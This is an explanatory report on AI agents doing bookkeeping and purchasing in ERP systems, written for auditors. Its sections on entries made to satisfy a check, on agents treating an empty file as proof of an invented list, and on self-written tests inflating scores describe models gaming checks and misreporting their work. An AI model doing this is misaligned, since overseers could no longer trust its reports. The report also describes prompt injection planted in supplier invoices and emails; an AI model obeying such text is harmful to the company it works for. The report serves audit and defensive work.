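Buying the checking agent from a different vendor helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even if they came from different developers.

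*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the others outvoted it too often.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell together exactly, and earlier research puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. So KPMG is right that a team of people is more diverse, but its warning should also cover agents that use different models.

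These studies used exams and forecasts, in which a model has little to check its answer against. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested something closer to review work. A model had written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 64 of the 150 errors. One review by that model and one by a strong model from another developer found 85 and missed 65. But two reviews by the outside model did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

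A checking agent can also lose its independence during the review. In experiments on audit judgments, *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) examined agents that changed an estimate because a reviewer disagreed without offering evidence. The agents worked out the new figure from the facts of the case and usually didn't mention the reviewer. An auditor reading the record would see two calculations that agreed and could easily mistake them for independent checks. The paper warns that agents reviewing each other may converge in the same way. The agents also changed their estimates when they received supporting documents, as a good reviewer should.

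Agents can also mislead each other through shared files. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in 2025 in which an OpenAI model invented a list of 93 contacts. An Anthropic model, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with its name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. At the manufacturer, a payment agent might similarly accept an empty file called "supplier approvals, March" as evidence of approval.

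#### A fixed rule or a person

A fixed rule doesn't make the same errors as a language model. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much rules help in a simulated hospital. Six agents wrote entries for patients' records, and in nearly half the cases an outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement, like the supplier's promise to deliver 100 parts.

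| Safeguard | Runs with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, rules and a second model as checker | 13.2% |

The small improvement from the rules alone could be due to chance, but the improvement from the rules and checker together was statistically significant. However, about two-thirds of the actions the safeguards blocked would have been harmless.

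A radiology record is full of judgments that are hard to turn into rules. Purchasing records contain more numbers, so rules should work better there. The three-way match, for example, relies on the warehouse's count, which the payables agent can't change. A second model could have some of the same independence if the manufacturer showed it the order and the receipt but not the supplier's email or the first agent's conclusion.

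Likewise, a person who reviews the agent's work provides a separate check only if they look beyond the agent's summary, as a warehouse supervisor does by counting the parts.

### Changing what an agent posts without posting anything

Even when a company carefully separates duties among its agents, one person may still be able to control them all through their settings. BDO warns that the ability to configure workflows, change approval paths, modify tolerances or build bots can be as serious a weakness as a traditional access conflict. An agent's important settings include its written instructions, or prompt.

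| Setting | Example of a change | Effect on the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Accept a supplier's timesheet as proof of work | The agent posts invoices for services that no manager has confirmed |
| Tolerance | Allow a 3% difference in quantity instead of 2% | Suppliers can bill for more goods than they deliver |
| Confidence threshold | Post without review at 70% instead of 95% | Doubtful matches no longer go to a person |
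| Routing | Send small exceptions to another approver | A less careful, or dishonest, approver decides |

Suppose Paul Dietz, the analyst who built the manufacturer's agent, has a cousin who runs a consulting firm that is already an approved supplier. Normally, the agent posts an invoice for services only after a manager confirms the work. Dietz adds a line to the prompt saying that the supplier's own timesheet is enough for invoices under $5,000. The cousin then bills $4,800 a month, or $57,600 a year, for work nobody did.

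Dietz can edit an agent that posts invoices, but he passes the conflict test because he has no permission of his own to create suppliers, post invoices or approve payments. The agent's name is on every entry, and the agent has followed its instructions. Other suppliers' small invoices go through under the same rule, so the cousin's don't stand out. To catch this in advance, the auditor has to treat the right to edit an agent as if it included all of that agent's permissions. The test then counts Dietz as able to post invoices, and the conflict shows up.

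A 2022 criminal case shows how this kind of access can serve a fraud, although it involved ordinary program code and no AI. Prosecutors charged a software engineer at Zulily, an online retailer in Seattle, with taking $302,278.52, mostly by changing the checkout code to send some customers' shipping fees to an account he controlled. According to the King County Prosecuting Attorney's *The State of Washington v. Ermenildo Valdez Castro* (2022), Zulily soon noticed that the amounts it billed and received didn't match, and asked a team that included the engineer to investigate. Prosecutors allege that he then changed the code so that affected customers paid for shipping twice, once to Zulily and once to him, which would have made Zulily's figures match again. They also cite notes on his laptop about updating audit logs and disabling alarms. These are accusations, not a court's findings.

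Changing a prompt takes less skill than changing checkout code, because anyone who can write a clear sentence can do it. In May 2025, an xAI employee changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, which then began to bring up South African racial politics in answers to questions about baseball and video games, as Newsday (2025) reported. xAI said in a statement that its existing review process for such changes "was circumvented" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). Users noticed within about a day because the answers were public and bizarre. A change to an ERP agent's prompt that affected only small invoices for services could go unnoticed for months.

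Four separations would make such a fraud much harder:

- **Editing and approval.** Whoever writes a change can't approve it or put it into use. *Control 2.8* (2026), a set of guidelines for financial firms, likewise says that no one person should initiate, approve and deploy an agent. The xAI case suggests that the software itself should refuse an unapproved edit, because people can ignore a written procedure.
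- **Editing and purchasing.** Whoever can edit the agent has no rights over suppliers, invoices or payments.
- **Editing and investigation.** Someone else looks into discrepancies and controls the logs and alarms. COSO similarly wants different people to configure an agent and review its results.
- **Posting and editing.** The agent can't change its own prompt, tolerances or threshold.

With the first separation in place, Dietz would need the approver's help, or at least the approver's inattention. But a single setting can remove that need. Chen and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a mode that requires approvals, Codex could bring about 597 of the outcomes they examined, but it needed a second participant, either a person or a reviewing model, for 279 of those. In "Full Access" mode, it could bring about only two more outcomes, but it no longer needed a second participant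 for any outcome. The right to switch an agent's mode therefore belongs in the conflict table too.

A small finance department, such as Garner Health's, may not have enough people for all four separations. BDO accepts that full separation isn't always practical and recommends independent reviews, reconciliations and exception monitoring for the conflicts that remain. At a company of that size, someone outside the accounting team could compare the current prompt with the last approved version each month.

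### Can existing conflict rules cover agents?

Oracle suggests that companies may not need a new system to manage these conflicts. In its Fusion software, a customer can map an agent's actions to the same conflict rules that apply to human roles and handle any exceptions in the same way. Because an agent may chain steps that employees would normally carry out separately, Oracle advises customers to look for conflicting combinations even if each step is valid by itself. For the riskiest actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details, it suggests that the agent propose the change, a person approve it, and the system carry it out.

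This is a sensible answer for agents that work within one system, but the customer must have installed and configured Oracle's risk management software or an equivalent. Oracle describes the mapping as something to consider and gives no example of a customer that has done it. The customer would also have to map the orchestrator's reach, because agents A and B would still pass if they were mapped separately.

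The work grows when the chain crosses several systems. The company needs a list of all its agents that shows who can direct or edit each one. Acciarri and Sullivan warn that employees may have built some of these agents with simple tools, without the IT department knowing. The company also has to translate each vendor's permissions into common terms, because a rule against creating and paying the same supplier works only if the software recognizes both actions in every system. Finally, the company has to identify the same orchestrator in every system, even if it appears under its own name in SAP and as a service account in Workday.

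Testing what agents can reach will also produce many false alarms, because an orchestrator that runs the whole purchasing process can reach nearly everything. The company can narrow the search by testing transactions instead of permissions. For each supplier, it lists everyone, human or agent, who decided to create the supplier and everyone who decided to pay it. The two lists should not overlap. If the orchestrator handled 12 new suppliers and 3,000 payments in a month, and 20 of those payments went to the new suppliers, the auditor has 20 payments to examine.

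To run this test, the company needs an identifier that follows each transaction through every system, as Acciarri and Sullivan recommend. The test would still miss PwC's 87 commissions, because nobody had listed posting revenue and paying commission as a conflict. To catch those, the company needs the separate rule on margins.

Limiting which agents the orchestrator may call is an easier way to prevent the conflict. KPMG advises companies to define the order in which agents work and to block unapproved actions between them. The manufacturer could let its purchasing orchestrator call agent A but not agent B, and have a manager start each payment run. The orchestrator's reach would then be {create supplier}, and it would pass the ordinary conflict test because it could no longer combine the conflicting duties.

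## How often do agents err, and can outsiders mislead them?

AI models classify ordinary transactions fairly accurately, but in 2026 tests even the best ones rarely completed a difficult month-end task without an error. Outsiders can also mislead an agent through the emails and invoices it reads, although some models are misled far less often than others. Almost all the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Public evidence is lacking on how often agents post wrong entries in companies' live ERP systems.

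### Bookkeeping and the month-end close

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the work of a staff accountant: reconciling accounts, posting transactions, explaining variances and calculating accruals. Accounting experts designed ten fictional companies, each at a month-end close, and wrote 16 tasks for each. The models had accounting software, email, spreadsheets and PDFs, and needed to find and read seven or eight files for a typical task. Another model graded the answers against the experts' checklists of about 14 points each. In a trial, its grades agreed with those of human experts 97% of the time.

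The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, earned 56.4% of the points. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 earned 52.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 51.5%. Fable 5 earned 58.6% on posting transactions and 51.0% on accruals and supporting schedules.

A ledger entry with the right account but the wrong amount is still wrong, so partial credit matters little. Each model attempted every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts. For 93 of the 160 tasks, no model produced a completely correct answer in any attempt.

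These error rates come from deliberately hard cases, not everyday invoices. The researchers kept only companies whose tasks had already proved hard for three leading models, and the experts had planted contradictions in the files. The models also couldn't ask questions, which a sensible accountant would often do before posting. All nine models date from July 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

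Models score much higher on simpler work. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, wrote a benchmark of about 100 questions in eight categories. ERP News reports that models were over 90% accurate at classifying transactions and creating journal entries, but much less accurate on the month-end close. Each category has 12 or 13 questions, so one answer changes a category's score by about eight percentage points.

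The number of steps explains much of the difference. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 14-step task without an error about 49% of the time.

Few of these tests include people for comparison. In one that does, Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, leading models and outsourced accountants classified the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses, and the models did better. Digits sells accounting software and included its own product in the test, so it had an interest in the outcome. In an earlier Digits test, on 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses, no general-purpose model reached 70%, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). The two tests used different transactions, but the newer one suggests that an auditor shouldn't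 assume a clerk would have classified an entry better than the agent did.

### Purchasing and invoices

*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) tests agents on ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used open-source ERP system. In a typical task, the agent has to fill customers' orders at the lowest cost, using existing stock, suppliers or the company's own factory. It creates the purchase orders, manufacturing orders and invoices, and must follow rules about deadlines, suppliers and deposits. Some of the rules appear only in notes on the supplier and product records. A program checks the final state of the database.

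The agents followed all the rules in 25.9% of trials. That average covers weak and strong models, working either through screenshots and clicks or through Odoo's programming interface. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 60.7% of the tasks at least once in five attempts through the programming interface, compared with 38.3% from screenshots. When agents followed all the rules, their plans were usually close to the best possible. Their main weakness was breaking explicit rules, which would worry an auditor more than a plan that cost slightly too much.

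An agent's accuracy can also depend heavily on how it was built. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build agents that compare supplier invoices with contracts and company policy and flag anything wrong. Each model built three agents, and the researchers tested them on 60 new invoices, counting the worst of the three results for each invoice. Claude Opus 5's agents scored 97% in one set-up, but 26% when the researchers told Opus 5 to write its own tests and keep improving the agent against them. The two set-ups used the same underlying software and differed only in that instruction.

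Those self-written tests were often too easy, with a median of seven or eight examples. In one case, an earlier model, Opus 4.8, revised its invoice agent and raised the agent's score on its own test by 55 points, but the score on the new invoices didn't change. A company should therefore be wary of test scores that come from the agent's builder, whether that is a person or a model.

Agents also make errors when they only read the ERP system. *FORCE-Bench* (2026) tested agents' answers to questions about data in Dynamics 365 Finance, such as how many invoices are waiting for approval and whether orders, receipts and invoices match. An agent designed for that system scored 0.77 for accuracy, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.67 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.56. A manager might approve a payment because of a wrong answer, even though the answer itself doesn't change the ledger.

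### Results from working companies

In *FinRobot*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) fed records of 607 wire transfers and 250 employee reimbursements from a mid-sized financial institution into a system of agents, which worked out how each process ran and proposed a faster version. The time for a wire transfer fell from 15 minutes to 9, and for a reimbursement from 2.5 days to 4.25 hours. The error rate on reimbursement invoices fell from 12.6% to 0.8%.

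The paper's headline claim of a 94% drop in errors comes from that last result. It doesn't apply to the wire transfers, for which the paper gives no error rate. The system's own designers made the before-and-after comparison, which had no control group. They don't define an error or state how many invoices they checked. They can't simply have counted faulty reimbursements, because 12.6% of 250 is 31.5. They also introduced automatic checks that compared each document with tax systems and company rules as soon as an employee uploaded it. Ordinary software can make such checks, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the agents.

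In a field study by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, accountants who used generative AI supported more clients and closed the books faster (Murray, 2025). They closed 7.5 days sooner on average, with no loss of quality, according to Public Accountant. But the accountants were still doing the job, so the study doesn't show how often an agent would be wrong if it posted alone.

A company with a posting agent could calculate a more useful error rate from its own ERP system, which records every reversal. If the agent posted 20,000 invoices in a year and staff reversed 300 of them because of its mistakes, the known error rate would be 1.5%. The true rate would be higher, since some errors are hard to notice.

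### Four kinds of error

Accountants find many mistakes through reconciliation, in which they compare two records of the same thing and explain any difference. For example, they compare the ledger's record of what the company owes a supplier with the supplier's own statement. The table shows how well reconciliation catches four kinds of error that the hypothetical manufacturer's agents could make.

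| Kind of error | Example | Would a reconciliation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread document | The agent reads a freight bill of $1,860 as $1,680 | Usually. The carrier's statement shows $180 more |
| Wrong classification | It records a $9,000 repair as a new machine | No. The company owes the repair firm $9,000 either way |
| Wrong judgement on an exception | It releases the invoice for 4,000 parts because of an email | Partly. $1,200 stays in the clearing account until the parts come, but nothing shows that the release lacked authority |
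| Entry made to satisfy a check | It moves the $1,200 to price differences so that the clearing account is empty | No. The entry removes the difference that someone would have investigated |

#### Misread documents

Some misreadings get past a reconciliation because the amount is right. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a nine-invoice trial in which the software failed to extract some invoice numbers, dates and amounts. The paper explains that a missing invoice number prevents the company from detecting duplicates, and a wrong date can put a cost in the wrong month. The output was in the correct format, so a format check alone would have passed it, but a second agent noticed the missing fields.

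#### Wrong classification

An example from Benchek and colleagues shows how matching balances can mislead. A law firm had paid $23,500 to contract attorneys for a client's case and recorded it as an expense, though the firm's own rules required recording it as an advance on the client's behalf. When Muse Spark 1.1 reconciled the advances account, it found a balance of zero in both the ledger and the supporting schedule. It concluded that the two agreed, which was true only because the $23,500 was missing from both.

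#### Wrong judgement

The same researchers classified 74 failures by the three best models. Reasoning errors accounted for 59% to 79% of each model's failures, and none came from using a tool incorrectly. The models often found the right documents and then drew the wrong conclusion. In one case, Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. The manufacturer's agent made a similar mistake when it accepted a supplier's promise as proof of delivery.

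An agent can also follow its instructions and still be wrong. In a worked example from *TRACE* (2026), an agent passes a $45,000 invoice because its written procedure requires a procurement review only from $50,000. The company has lowered the limit to $25,000 without updating the procedure. The supplier's record contains a flag requiring the review, and the purchase order shows procurement approval as pending. The agent sees both records, but the amounts match and its procedure doesn't mention the flag. Reconciling the figures would not reveal the error.

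#### Entries made to satisfy a check

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that a well-meant check can make models less likely to report a problem. The study had six models write journal entries and a balance sheet from each of 710 bundles of invented invoices, bank statements and contracts. In 230 bundles the documents contradicted each other, and the correct response was to flag the contradiction and post nothing. On the other 480, the best model produced an exactly correct balance sheet 46% of the time.

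In a smaller experiment, software showed three of the models where their balance sheets disagreed with their own entries and let them revise once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But the rate at which the models identified contradictory documents fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers think the feedback pushed the models towards making the numbers agree instead of questioning the documents.

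This experiment had only 23 contradictory bundles, and the fall for Gemini could be due to chance. None of the three models was among the strongest of 2026. The mechanism is still plausible, and an instruction to clear every difference before the close could have a similar effect on a payables agent. An auditor looking for such entries should start with adjustments that bring an account exactly to zero and have no supporting document.

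Tumpati and colleagues also found that even when Gemini 3 Flash chose the right accounts and amount, it listed the wrong supporting documents 52% of the time (an extra or missing document counted as wrong). This matters to anyone who has to trace an entry to its source. A stronger instruction to cite carefully made almost no difference. The totals are less of a concern, because an ERP system adds up the entries itself. For four of the six models, a balance sheet computed from the model's entries was correct much more often than one the model calculated itself.

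### How one error reaches the period-end figures

A company may use several agents for the close. The catalogue in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for calculating accruals, clearing open items, resolving differences between receipts and invoices, and reviewing account balances. Each agent works from what is already in the ledger, including entries that another agent got wrong.

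Suppose the manufacturer pays $2,000 a month for machine maintenance. In March it receives the usual bill and a $24,000 invoice for the year starting in April, when the supplier switches to annual billing. The agent that reads the invoice misses the line with the dates of service, so a second agent records the whole $24,000 as a March cost when it should be spread over those 12 months.

No maintenance bill arrives in April, so a third agent estimates one from the average of the previous three months, which is now $10,000.

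| Month | Correct cost | Recorded cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $2,000 | $26,000 | $24,000 too high |
| April | $2,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 too high |

The second and third agents acted correctly on the information they had. If nobody intervenes, the May estimate will be about $12,700, because the average now includes April's inflated figure. Comparing the ledger with the supplier's statement in March would not help, since the manufacturer does owe the $24,000. A person who compared the month's maintenance cost with the budget would see the problem at once. COSO's vanishing accrual also came from a change in billing, but in that case the process recorded too little.

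A 2025 experiment showed errors accumulating in this way on real data. Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, gave models a year of financial records from a software company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared their books with a human accountant's. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Later in the year, the difference grew to more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, according to Public Accountant. The models sometimes recorded transactions before correctly interpreting the source data, and then had difficulty correcting them.

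Penrose's benchmark, AccountingBench, tested models that are now well out of date, using only one company, so its percentages are of little use now. Its design is still useful because it covers more than one month, and a one-month test can't show whether an agent corrects its earlier mistakes or builds on them.

### Why supplier emails and invoices are a risk

A payables agent has to read emails and invoices written by outsiders. Its language model receives that text together with its instructions, and nothing inside the model reliably separates the two. In a prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in an email or invoice to try to make the agent follow them. If the agent does, it acts with its own valid permissions, and the ledger shows an ordinary entry by an approved account.

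#### Measured rates

In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 and several other models on a test by the security company Gray Swan. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts, using figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
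|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic had a stake in these figures, although an outside company designed the test. The range within the GPT-5.6 family matters to finance departments because a company that processes thousands of invoices a day may want to save money by using a smaller model.

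Resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. In late 2025, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 within ten attempts 33.6% of the time on a different Gray Swan test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios with agents that use a web browser.

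Results vary widely between tests on business documents. In one scenario in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), the attacker controlled the content of an invoice and tried to make an agent order an absurd quantity of stock. All 15 attempts against each of three models failed. In another, the attacker controlled a supplier's email and tried to make the agent rate it as safe. One attempt in 15 succeeded against a Claude Opus model, two against a Gemini model and none against GPT-5.4. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be well over 10% even where none succeeded.

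*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) covers 3,000 trials in which models processed industrial documents containing an injection. The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of all trials and 62.8% of those on procurement. Attacks meant to falsify the result had the highest success rate, at 74% on procurement.

The two papers used different models, documents and definitions of success, so it would be wrong to average their results or rely only on the more reassuring one. The rate for a payables agent depends on its model, instructions and surrounding software, and the company can learn it only by testing that agent.

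Laboratory rates also don't measure how often outsiders attack agents in live ERP systems. One documented case in business software involved Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. VentureBeat reports that testers successfully attacked it by injection in early 2026, and that the attack also worked with Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. This was a demonstration and involved no theft from a company's accounts.

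#### A false statement is not an injection

The supplier's email about the last 100 parts contains no hidden instruction. The agent correctly treated it as information, but the information may be false. A dishonest supplier could still mislead a model that resisted every prompt injection.

The same applies to an invoice for work that nobody did, or to a polite request to update a bank account. Companies faced these frauds long before they had agents. Better resistance to prompt injection won't prevent them, because the agent still lacks an independent source to check the claim against, such as the warehouse's count.

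### Limits outside the model

According to Schneier on Security, prompt injection cannot be prevented in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A company should therefore assume that an outsider will occasionally succeed and limit what the agent can do when that happens.

The ERP system, or a gateway like the one AWS puts in front of SAP, can refuse an agent's request regardless of what the model has concluded. The manufacturer could let its agent release a blocked invoice only if the missing goods are worth less than $500. This limit would stop the agent from releasing the invoice with 100 missing parts, worth $1,205. The manufacturer would also need a limit on the total for each supplier, because the agent could otherwise release 20 invoices with $499 of goods missing from each, or $9,980 in all. The agent must not be able to change these limits,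 and an insider acting alone should not be able to either.

**Bank details.** A thief who gets a supplier's account number changed could receive the whole $48,200, and every later payment until someone noticed. A person should approve every such change, as Oracle suggests. The approver should call the supplier on a number the company already had, because an approver who calls the number in the email is relying on the same outsider as the agent. The system should also hold payments to the new account until the approver has confirmed it.

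The agent that reads the mailbox doesn't need a tool that releases blocks. It could fill in a form with the order number, the quantity and the promised delivery date, and a fixed program could decide what happens next. An instruction hidden in an email would then not reach the part of the system that can post transactions. A false delivery date would still get through, so the program shouldn't accept a promised date as grounds for payment.

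Restricting an agent's tools doesn't seem to make it less accurate. Benchek and colleagues also ran most of their models in software modelled on Ramp's, which gives each agent only the tools it needs and checks every request before carrying it out. Scores barely changed, rising by 1.2 percentage points on average. That software differed in other ways too, so the evidence is weak, but it gives a company little reason to let an agent use every available tool.

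These limits also reduce the damage from ordinary errors. A rule that blocks payment for missing goods works the same way whether the agent misread the receipt, relied on the supplier's word or followed a hidden instruction. The limits do not catch the $9,000 repair recorded as a machine, because that entry breaks none of them and no outsider gains from it.

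## Does human review catch the mistakes?

An accountant who looked at the $9,000 repair would probably notice that it wasn't a machine. But usually a person reviews only the entries whose confidence scores fall below the company's threshold. Reviewers therefore can't catch errors in entries that score above it, and experiments suggest that they miss a good share of the errors in the entries they do see.

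### What a confidence score measures

A confidence score is a number, often from 0 to 100, that software attaches to a field it has read or a match it has made. A score of 95 means a 95% chance of being right only if someone has checked that about 95 of every 100 results with that score were right. Researchers call such a score calibrated.

Software can produce a confidence score in three simple ways, but all of them work poorly on invoices. It can prompt the model to rate its confidence, use the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text in its answer, or repeat the question several times and count how often the answer is the same.

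In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Singaporean bank OCBC had two models extract fields from 500 real invoices and output a confidence level for each field. When the researchers paired a correct field with an incorrect one, the correct field had the higher confidence 70% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking each model five times was no better, because a model that misreads an invoice often misreads it the same way every time.

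The researchers built another score from checks outside the model. These include whether the value appears on the page, whether it is in the usual place for similar invoices, whether net plus tax equals the total, and whether a second model agrees. They then measured how many fields a company could approve automatically while keeping errors among those fields below a chosen limit.

| Highest error rate allowed | Approved using the model's stated confidence | Approved using the combined score |
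|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1–0.3% | 28.1% |
| 10% | 0.1–1.6% | 49.4% |
| 20% | 0.6–12.2% | 66.5% |

Both models were small and got only a little over half of the fields right, so a company with a stronger model could approve more. But even the 5% limit is loose for accounting. If invoices have ten fields each, and each field independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of invoices will contain an error.

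*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) explains why a model's own confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. Many errors come from a bad scan or a confusing layout, and a model can copy a garbled number with high confidence. In Kumar's test of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, every field passed a 50% cut-off on stated confidence, although more than a quarter were wrong. Kumar, who works for the financial software company Perfios, also built a combined score. In a test of only 267 fields, 99.1% of those in the score's highest band were right.

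Even a well-calibrated confidence score for reading a document is weak evidence of sound accounting judgment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) also distinguishes the probability a model assigns to its own words from the probability that an accounting conclusion is correct.

### The errors that nobody sees

Suppose the manufacturer processes 20,000 invoices a month and its threshold sends 8% of them to a person. The error rates below are invented.

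| | Invoices | Share wrong | Errors | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted without review | 18,400 | 0.5% | 92 | 0 | 92 |
| Reviewed by a person | 1,600 | 5% | 80 | 48 (60%) | 32 |
| Total | 20,000 | 0.86% | 172 | 48 | 124 |

The threshold works as intended, since invoices below it are ten times as likely to be wrong as those above it. But no person saw 92 (74%) of the 124 remaining errors, so better reviewers could catch at most the other 32.

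The manufacturer could raise the threshold so that people review 3,200 invoices instead of 1,600. If the extra 1,600 contain 24 errors, the reviewed invoices would contain 104 errors and the unreviewed ones 68. At the old catch rate of 60%, about 110 errors would remain. But if the doubled workload reduces the catch rate to 45%, about 125 would remain, one more than before the change.

The manufacturer's reviewers never see the invoices that the agent posts on its own, so the manufacturer can't learn the 0.5% figure from them. Someone has to check a random sample of those invoices.

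### How finance teams review agents' work

IDC's survey findings, as the Cyprus Mail reports them, suggest that this kind of arrangement is common. Depending on the task, 70% to 74% of finance and accounting respondents either review only exceptions or keep people involved in most decisions. The figure combines two very different practices. A company that reviews only exceptions has the same problem with unseen errors as the manufacturer. Involving people in most decisions leaves fewer errors unseen but gives those people much more to read.

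IDC warns that human review can create a false sense of security. One danger is cognitive overload, in which the volume of decisions tires reviewers, delays their work and makes them miss warnings. The other is vigilance atrophy, in which staff become less alert after a system has run smoothly for a long time, and approve its decisions without proper scrutiny. The Cyprus Mail's report gives no measurements of either problem.

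*The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function* (Permenter and Bindels, 2026) reports on an IDC survey of 2,275 finance leaders, who estimated that checking the output of AI and other automated systems took about 12.9 hours a week. That figure is rough, because some respondents may have counted their own time and others their whole team's. Respondents also said that about 26% of the time AI saved them went into working out how it had reached its results. In interviews, finance leaders described errors that looked plausible and took an expert to notice. The accounting software company Sage sponsored the report.

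Fading vigilance is an old problem in aviation and medicine. "People just aren't great at boring vigilance tasks," Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business told American Banker. Improving the agent can make this worse. If 5% of the invoices a clerk reviews are wrong, the clerk sees 19 correct invoices for each wrong one. If the error rate falls to 1%, the clerk sees 99 and has even less reason to expect an error in the next one.

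### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) measured it in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by having teachers review identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either AI or a person. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that, among 1,300 teachers, the unfairness left in the marks after review was 22% larger when a harsh score carried the AI label.

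In an experiment closer to invoice work, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025, *Bias in the Loop*) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. The workers believed that AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and included deliberate errors.

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Altered figure, such as two confused digits | 82% |
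| Correct figure for the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the written rules for the task | 31% |

The lowest figure appears to come from a single table, and nobody did the task without a suggestion, so the task itself may explain many of the misses. Still, the release of the manufacturer's blocked invoice is an error of this kind, because the agent copied every number correctly and a reviewer would have to know the policy on partial deliveries to object.

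The workers also rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, when they had to type in the right one, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the best performers made no clear difference. Workers who were skeptical of AI did better than those who liked it. In many finance departments, a clerk can approve an invoice with one click but must write an explanation or call the warehouse to reject it, which probably discourages rejections just as having to type in the right figure did.

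Experts may do better than online workers. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the general public followed wrong AI advice on an easy identification task an estimated 18.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% for US Military Academy cadets. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and the other studies of this kind found a much weaker bias.

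#### Accountants and auditors

Choi and Xie's field study suggests that seniority also matters among accountants. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when it was flagged as uncertain. If a company gives its review queue to its newest clerks, invoices that fall below the confidence threshold may go to the people least likely to question them.

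Financial managers may give more weight to recommendations from AI than to those from people. In an experiment described by the Wisconsin School of Business, managers received an auditor's recommended value for a patent, based on either AI or human work. At companies that use AI, managers accepted a figure nearly 20% closer to the recommendation when the recommendation came from AI, a difference of about $1.05 million. This is evidence that managers trust AI, but it doesn't show that they miss its errors, because the AI's figure wasn't necessarily wrong.

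Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports on an experiment in which 84 external auditors judged the value of a client's business unit. Those who thought their tools were more sophisticated leaned further towards the answer they believed their supervisors wanted. Similarly, at month-end, when a supervisor wants the queue cleared, a clerk could be more inclined to approve an agent's postings if the agent seems sophisticated.

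Other research suggests that auditors sometimes trust AI too little. Gies College of Business (2026) describes two experiments in which auditors who felt that AI threatened the value of their skills defensively discounted good AI-supported advice. *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* (Holmstrom and Peters) cites earlier findings that auditors rely less on contradictory evidence from AI than on the same evidence from a human specialist.

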